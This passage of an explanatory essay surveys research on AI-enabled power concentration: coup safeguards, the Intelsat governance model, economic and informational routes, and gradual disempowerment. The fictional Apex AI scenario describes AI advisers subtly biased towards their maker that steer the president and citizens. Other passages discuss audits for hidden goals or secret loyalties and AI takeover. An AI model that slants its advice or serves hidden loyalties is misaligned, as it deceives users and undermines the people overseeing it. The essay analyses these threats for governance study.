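- **Racing.** One project would end the race between Western companies, which tempts them to neglect safety. But regulation could also slow that race, and competitors have reasons to expose each other's faults. Pooling chips might increase the American lead over China and leave time to pause later. It might also cause China to centralise, and bureaucracy could slow the American project down.
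- **Security.** One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more attractive target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones.

Neither argument clearly supports a single project, but the effect on power is easier to predict. A single project could let companies compete to sell its models and could place formal checks on its leaders, but these would be policies it could abandon once it was powerful. Companies with rivals, by contrast, have to sell good products to survive. If a government centralises AI development anyway, the coup report recommends a public-private partnership overseen by courts, legislative committees and ideally allied nations.

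Hadshar and MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) proposes a different precedent, Intelsat, the organisation that built the global satellite communications network. The United States had the technology to act alone in the early 1960s, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested, received a return and had free access to the technical information. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and contracted out the engineering to competing firms. Intelsat launched a satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.

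Each country's votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States began with about 60%, and the rules guaranteed it a majority. Important decisions also needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

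Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a multilateral AI project could limit the danger by contracting with several companies of similar ability. She acknowledged that this would fail in a massive intelligence explosion. She also worries that any international body with so much power would need a constitution written from scratch for a world nobody has seen. She and MacAskill say governments should consider this model alongside others, but they do not claim that a multilateral project is the right approach.

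The comparison between Intelsat and an international AGI project is weakest on military power. Armies set up their own satellite systems, so the network that the United States gave up control of was mainly commercial. AGI would have far more important military uses, and a country in the lead would have more to lose by sharing votes. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project with many member states could stop the technology from spreading.

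MacAskill's later proposal for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also draws on Intelsat. He argues that most of the benefit would come from a project that both has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Such a monopoly is hard to combine with Hadshar's reliance on several comparable developers, unless they all work inside the project.

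### Ways the safeguards could fail or backfire

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup may be powerful enough to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues agree, but they think some safeguards would survive. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and a company that stopped sharing information would anger those who relied on that information. Leaders would also find it harder to justify removing safeguards that impose little burden. Many leaders might be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling obstacles. This last argument is plausible for executives who are gradually tempted to seize power, but less reassuring about elected leaders who have already begun to remove checks on their power.

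Hadshar herself notes that some safeguards may only change who is likely to seize power. Government oversight makes a company coup harder, but it gives officials more control over the companies. Even alignment audits could have this effect. In her example, a well-meaning company secretly builds in a way to switch off its systems if a government misuses them, and an audit removes that protection. The example shows a real drawback of audits, but it relies on the company using its secret control well, and nobody outside could verify that it would. Hadshar compares designing safeguards to drafting the US Constitution, where each new check needs a check of its own. She told 80,000 Hours that she had no robust answer to whether people should trust companies or governments more.

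Leaders could also use fear of a coup to justify one. In the LessWrong discussion with Davidson and colleagues, a reader suggested that leaders might respond to that fear by installing their own allies to supervise AI companies. Others answered that such alliances often break down, so most people would do better to join together to prevent any coup. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that people might try to seize power because they expect their rivals to, and adds that public research could give plotters ideas.

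Hadshar responds by keeping her public writing abstract and calm. She changed the subject of her 80,000 Hours article from AI-enabled coups to extreme power concentration, partly because she thought framing the issue around coups was more politically divisive. Because she isn't technical, she doubts that she would teach an AI executive a new technical trick, but she might give a useful idea to a head of state in a country with little AI. Research on audits and transparency is harder to misuse than detailed accounts of how to take over. The coup report contains both, although its scenarios leave out most of the practical detail.

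Another LessWrong reader argued that preventing coups might be a mistake. The reader supposed that a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value, that an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and that a human takeover would prevent an AI one. On those assumptions, anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should prefer the human takeover. Davidson rejects the first assumption, since he has argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than AI takeover.

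A participant in the same discussion disputed the third premise. Plotters would have to give AI systems the means to seize power, with few humans to supervise them. If the systems then handed power to the plotters, alignment was probably working, and AI takeover was unlikely anyway. A coup would therefore happen mostly in cases where nobody would otherwise have taken over. The participant accepted that some safeguards against coups could make AI takeover more likely, so each needs to be examined separately. Alignment audits should reduce both risks, because they look for hidden goals whether a person inserted them or they arose by accident in training.

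### What AI companies have adopted

Since January 2026, Anthropic's constitution, its name for a model spec, has prohibited its Claude models from helping any person or group take extreme and illegitimate control of society, the military or the economy, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company said it also trained some specialised models that did not fully fit it. In late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec had a less specific rule against using the company's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. Both documents are consistent with the coup report's advice, but this does not show that the report influenced them.

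Contract terms faced a harder test in February 2026, when the US Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the models were not reliable enough for such weapons, which is a different concern from coups. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department that it said contained similar limits.

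The dispute supports the claim that a government cannot simply rewrite a supplier's terms, but it also shows that a government can punish the supplier and buy from a competitor. Contract limits would therefore protect much better if all the leading developers insisted on the same ones.

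## Economic and informational routes to extreme power concentration

A coup gives a small group control of one state, whereas extreme power concentration would let a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future without effective checks. According to Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article, no country earns more than a quarter of world income today, and no company earns as much as 1%. A coup might therefore be only one step towards extreme power concentration, and a group might also gain that much power without one.

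In April 2025, 80,000 Hours published *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short page that drew largely on the coup report. The article has two dates because it replaced that page, in an update that the 80,000 Hours audio version dates to December 2025. Hadshar's first draft was about coups. When Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 18 December, Hadshar said she had wanted a less divisive subject and had also come to care more about other ways of gaining power. In a forum comment, she said she now worried more about AI making people economically useless than she had several years earlier, when she wrote an essay with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt.

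Her article describes three routes: deliberate seizures of power, economic forces, and epistemic interference, which erodes most people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests.

### The economic route

About half of world income, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, employers will instead pay the owners of AI systems and computer chips, who are far fewer than the workers. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

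Hadshar also expects AI to make it easier to turn money into labour. Today, a billionaire who wants something done has to find willing people with the right skills, and very large organisations are hard to run. With AI, the billionaire could pay for more computing power and run more copies of the AI. Wealth would then bring power faster than it does now, and that power would bring more wealth.

Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear, and governments might try to please the companies instead. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who developed this argument, call this effect the intelligence curse.

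Citizens would also lose their means of protest. Strikes work because somebody needs the strikers' labour, and rebellion would be harder against an automated army. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that cancelling an election would seriously damage a government today, but might do it no harm in a fully automated economy. She doesn't think this is the most likely outcome.

All this could be a long way off. In a survey cited in the article, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2116. Manual workers might gain influence for a time, since AI may replace office work first. Hadshar sees this as a chance to strengthen institutions while ordinary people still have bargaining power.

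Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the new wealth. But rich countries now send very little of their money to poor ones, so people in countries without AI companies might get nothing. Even generous payments would depend on the goodwill of whoever made them.

Qureshi objected that pensioners and unemployed people can vote although they produce little. Hadshar replied that most people do not live in democracies, and that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. Her first point does little to answer this for established democracies, where the objection is strongest. For those countries, her case depends on how large a change it would be if the economy no longer needed human labour. Every past economy has needed it, and Hadshar considers the change similar in size to the adoption of farming, when societies became much more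 hierarchical.

### The comparison with oil states

Some countries that depend on oil or diamonds treat their people badly, a pattern known as the resource curse. In the interview, Hadshar put oil's share of government revenue at about 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the money as its own. She gave these figures from memory, and they are best read as a rough ranking because the real shares change with the oil price and differ among the Gulf states.

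Norway has remained democratic, for at least two possible reasons. One is that it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which would be good news for other old democracies. Another is that oil supplies a smaller part of its revenue, which would be bad news if AI eventually supplies nearly all revenue everywhere. Norway also saves its oil income in a fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year, so its government still relies mainly on other taxes.

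These examples cannot show which explanation is right, because Norway differs from the other countries in both respects. A fully automated United States would have old institutions like Norway's and would depend on one industry as heavily as Equatorial Guinea does. None of Hadshar's examples combines the two. Another difference is that oil states usually own their oil, while private companies own most advanced AI. Those companies could threaten to move or withhold their services, so the government might have less power over them than an oil state has over its wells.

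### Outgrowing the world and claiming space

A single country or company might also become richer than everyone else combined. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would produce half of world output after about five years and 99% after about 25.

Such a lead would be hard to keep up for so long, and Hadshar's article lists several conditions. The country would probably need more than half of world output before it tried to break away. It would have to give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. Its leaders would also have to accept that a faction inside the country might later do the same to them. Hadshar thinks this route requires quite a large intelligence explosion. When a reader suggested that economies of scale alone might let one country dominate, Hadshar replied that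 this would happen only if its AI were also far better than everyone else's.

The first country or company to reach distant space resources might be able to keep them indefinitely. This depends on whether later arrivals could build faster spacecraft and whether anyone can defend a star system, both of which are uncertain according to the article.

### Epistemic interference

Almost everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, including most people who are powerful today. They would have good reason to stop it if they saw it coming, so Hadshar looks for reasons they might not.

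The first is secrecy about what AI systems can do. AI companies and governments may hide this, and even honest ones may find it hard to publish without revealing sensitive information. Rapid change would make the problem worse, because only people with the best AI might be able to keep up. Everyone else would come to rely on AI advisers, which could favour the companies that built them. A company might train its AI to favour it, or might not notice that its training had this effect.

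Powerful people could also use AI to manipulate others. Lobbyists could use it to study every member of Congress and tailor arguments, money and help with re-election to each one. But the powerful might also gain an advantage without deceiving anyone. A government or large company could run millions of copies of its best model on one question, using data that nobody else has. Journalists and opposition parties would have only weaker public models.

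Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours how this might look in the United States. In her scenario, elections continue, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies. Few people have jobs, so voters choose whoever promises the largest payments from the state. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public reads. Most voters accept this because they are getting richer, or because they care more about other issues, such as whether AI systems should have rights.

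Qureshi mainly objected that people are harder to fool than this suggests. She cited a study co-written by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources. She added that few people would trust ChatGPT's opinion of OpenAI. Hadshar replied that the study describes how people get information now, and that she expects most of what people read to reach them through AI. People may have to rely on AI if there is too much to follow unaided. Hadshar worries less about the general public than about smaller groups that limit the powerful, such as journalists and judges. She also conceded that if AI systems became obviously unreliable, people might stop using them, which would prevent some of the worst outcomes.

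Mercier's evidence counts against fears of mass persuasion, and Hadshar accepts that AI may not persuade people much better than humans do. His evidence is less relevant to unequal access to analysis, which could concentrate power without anyone believing anything false. But Hadshar calls epistemic interference the least studied of the three routes, and most of what she describes is still a prediction.

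Hadshar also suggests that rich and influential people might fail to act because they may be unable to tell ordinary lobbying from a permanent loss of power, and that anyone who owns investments might be making too much money to complain. She notes that companies and countries are already racing for AI dominance, although cooperation might serve them better.

### How the routes combine

A fictional scenario in Hadshar's article combines all three routes. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates its own research. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's computer systems.

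By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, but the council's AI systems, which are subtly biased towards Apex, predict economic collapse if he does. Citizens get the same answer from their own AI advisers because the two companies built those too. The merger goes ahead, and by 2035 the executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

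In this story Apex's wealth makes the government dependent on it, and biased advice stops people from objecting. If someone had seized power earlier, the effects would have been similar, because the new rulers would have controlled money and information. Hadshar thinks one route alone might be enough, but she worries most about combinations of routes.

The speed of AI progress also affects each route differently. A secret robot army or an attempt to outgrow the world would require a large intelligence explosion, but a government could stop depending on taxpayers without one, and this could take decades. Epistemic interference may matter more if progress is slower, because biased information takes time to produce political power. Hadshar would expect institutions to adapt if change continued at today's pace, but she finds it implausible that this pace will continue.

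### Why it could last

Past tyrannies have ended for reasons that might no longer apply. Other countries defeated Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single world power would have no rivals. AI systems could also continue to enforce a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. If several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement dividing the world's resources among them, although nobody knows whether this is technically possible.

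Hadshar is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, and she thinks ten years of extreme power concentration would be bad enough to justify preventing it. Stead and Hobbs, who thank her for comments on their work, use a narrower definition. They count a case as extreme only if AI gives a few people power, those people use it to disempower most others, and the result becomes too entrenched for anyone to meaningfully challenge or reverse. Under this definition, a dictatorship that fell after ten years might not count, though nobody could have known at the start that it would fall.

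### Reasons to doubt the danger

Power may stay dispersed without special effort. AI might turn out less capable than Hadshar expects, or competitors might keep up with the leader. Voters, courts and rival elites would defend their own positions. Fear of misaligned AI could also make plotters reluctant to rely on it. Hadshar accepts all these possibilities and gives no probability for extreme power concentration. She said in December 2025 that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

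Some social scientists reject the premise more completely. They regard large language models as a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, that reorganises relations between people. They expect AI to clash with existing institutions in messy and varied ways, and think stories about all-powerful AI distract from this. They may well be right that the change will be uneven, which would slow the economic route. But that route requires AI that does most paid work more cheaply than people, not an all-powerful machine, and very few people could still control a bureaucracy of obedient software.

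A different objection is that concentrated power could make the world safer. A single developer would have no competitors to race against, a single world power would have nobody to fight, and fewer people would have access to AI that can design biological weapons. Hadshar answers that regulation and international agreements could also reduce these dangers, and that the struggle to become the single power might make them worse in the meantime because everyone would fear losing permanently. She does not claim to know whether concentrating power would increase or reduce other AI risks overall.

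Hadshar thinks life under extreme power concentration might also be comfortable, but she doesn't find this very reassuring. AI could make almost everyone richer than today's richest people if the rulers chose to share, and rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to persecute opponents. But people who seize power may be unusually cruel or selfish, and secure rulers would also have less reason to keep their promises. Even kind rulers would impose a narrow set of values on everyone else, whereas Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she wants different parts of the universe to do different things.

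### Davidson and gradual disempowerment

Hadshar and Davidson agree that all three routes matter. By her account, she gives more weight than he does to economics and public understanding, while he considers power grabs more central. But Davidson has also considered economics, and the argument about outgrowing the world comes from him.

The disagreement affects what people should work on now. Hadshar thinks a seizure of power might come at the end of a long and confusing process, after today's institutions have changed. Plans to protect the present US government from a coup might then be useless. But the coup safeguards are more specific than anything yet proposed for the economic route. She also agreed with Qureshi that people deliberately seeking power are more worrying than impersonal forces, and thinks such people will probably be involved.

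Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and colleagues set out the idea in a paper that describes many of the same pressures as Hadshar's article, but in their account AI systems may end up with the power, even if nobody planned it. David Duvenaud, who also researches the subject, points out that existing elites can lose too. England's landowners had wealth and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new fortunes.

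Hadshar's article covers only cases in which humans hold the power. She told 80,000 Hours that she limited it this way for "analytical simplicity" and does not think the distinction is very important. The distinction does matter for some safeguards, because an audit for secret loyalties could stop a plotter but would do little about a slow, unplanned loss of influence. More openness about what AI companies are doing would help with both.

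### Tools for public understanding

This overlap is one reason Hadshar, when asked to choose, puts work on public understanding first. Such work could help against all three routes and against other dangers from AI. Her note *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (April 2026) gives a fuller argument, though she wrote it in half an hour and deliberately presented only the case in favour.

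The note uses a list of four ways democracies decline. A strong party may capture the legislature, as in Hungary, or a populist president may use public support to override other institutions, as in Venezuela. Both need many supporters, so Hadshar argues they would become difficult if everyone correctly understood their own interests. In the other two, the executive seizes power, as in Tunisia, or elites make a deal, as in Guatemala. These could still succeed against an informed public, although courts and legislatures might resist more firmly if they knew voters supported them.

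She also argues from history that leaders who dismantle democracy usually attack free expression and civil society first. But she cites other scholars who think such leaders first attack the courts or the separation of powers. If those scholars are right, better public information might come too late to protect either.

Her strongest argument is that developers can build these tools without waiting for a new law or an AI company's permission. Some would be useful even if few people adopted them, such as forecasting systems for officials or software that helps journalists search public records. Others, such as tools that track how reliable a source has been, would help society most if many people used and trusted them.

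Hadshar described several such tools in early 2026 with Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut. Their *Design Sketches: Angels-on-the-Shoulder* appeared in January, according to Forethought's *ForeCast* feed (2026), and an overview followed in February. In April she and Cotton-Barratt discussed the ideas on Forethought's podcast. Their topics included ways to verify arms agreements without revealing confidential information, according to Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*.

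She had discussed the wider problem with Ammann in ForeCast's *Checks, Balances, and Power Concentration* (2025). They considered whether "checks and balances" would be a better name for the subject than "power concentration", and talked about how hard it is to know where power really lies. They also discussed transparency and whistleblower protections, which would give any new tools more reliable information.

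Hadshar acknowledges that tools that help people coordinate could also help plotters. But plotters are few and can already talk privately, so they may have less to gain than the many people who would need to act together against them. This advantage would disappear if only the powerful had the best tools.
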